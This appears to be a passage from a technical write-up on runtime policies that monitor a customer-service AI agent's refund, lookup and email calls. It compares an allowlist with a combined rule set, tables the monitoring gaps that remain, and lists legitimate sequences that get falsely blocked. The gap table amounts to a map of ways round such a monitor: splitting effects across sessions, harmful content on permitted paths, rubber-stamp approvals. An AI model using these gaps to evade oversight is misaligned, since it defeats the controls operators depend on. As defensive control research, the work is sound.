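|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative | 353 | 271 | 97 |
| Original allowlist | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Combined | 52 | 35 | 6 |

In all six sequences with a refund, the agent looks up the order and gets an approval first, and none contains a second refund. In the three earlier traces, the policy correctly refuses the duplicate refund and the refund for the wrong order, and permits a second lookup after the approval. Unlike the original allowlist, it lets the agent answer a parcel enquiry, explain a rejected approval, or close a case after a refund.

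It does less about the other gaps:

| Gap | Result under the combined policy |
|---|---|
| An equivalent action that no rule names | Blocked, unless someone lists the new tool as a lookup |
| A precondition met only in form | The agent cannot approve its own refund, but a person may approve without reading |
| An effect split across sessions or agents | Remains unless all of them share one history |
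| Harmful content on a permitted path | Remains, since an email can still be false |
| A loop without a limit | Remains for lookups and emails |
| A broad tool | Remains if the lookup tool accepts any query |
| An event or fact that the monitor never sees | Remains |

Unrestricted reading is reasonable here because the lookup tool returns one order and the email tool writes only to the customer. If lookups could return other customers' records, the company would need another rule to keep that information out of emails. A tool that fetches web pages should still be restricted, because exempting one let more attacks through in Shavit's tests.

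The combined policy still causes some false blocks:

| Sequence | Why the agent might need it | Refused call |
|---|---|---|
| L, A, E, R, E | It tells the customer about the approval before sending the money | R |
| L, L, A, A, R, R, E | It handles two orders together | The second A |
| L, A, R, R, E | The first refund failed | The second R |
| L, C | It closes a duplicate case without writing to the customer | C |

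The author can permit the first, second and fourth by adding paths to the allowlist. The second rule still requires each refund to have its own approval, so these additions do not permit an unapproved payment. Retrying the failed refund is harder to permit because both the allowlist and the second rule block it. The company could allow another attempt when the payment system reports a definite failure. But after a timeout, the payment may already have gone through, so the agent should first check its status or ask for a new approval.
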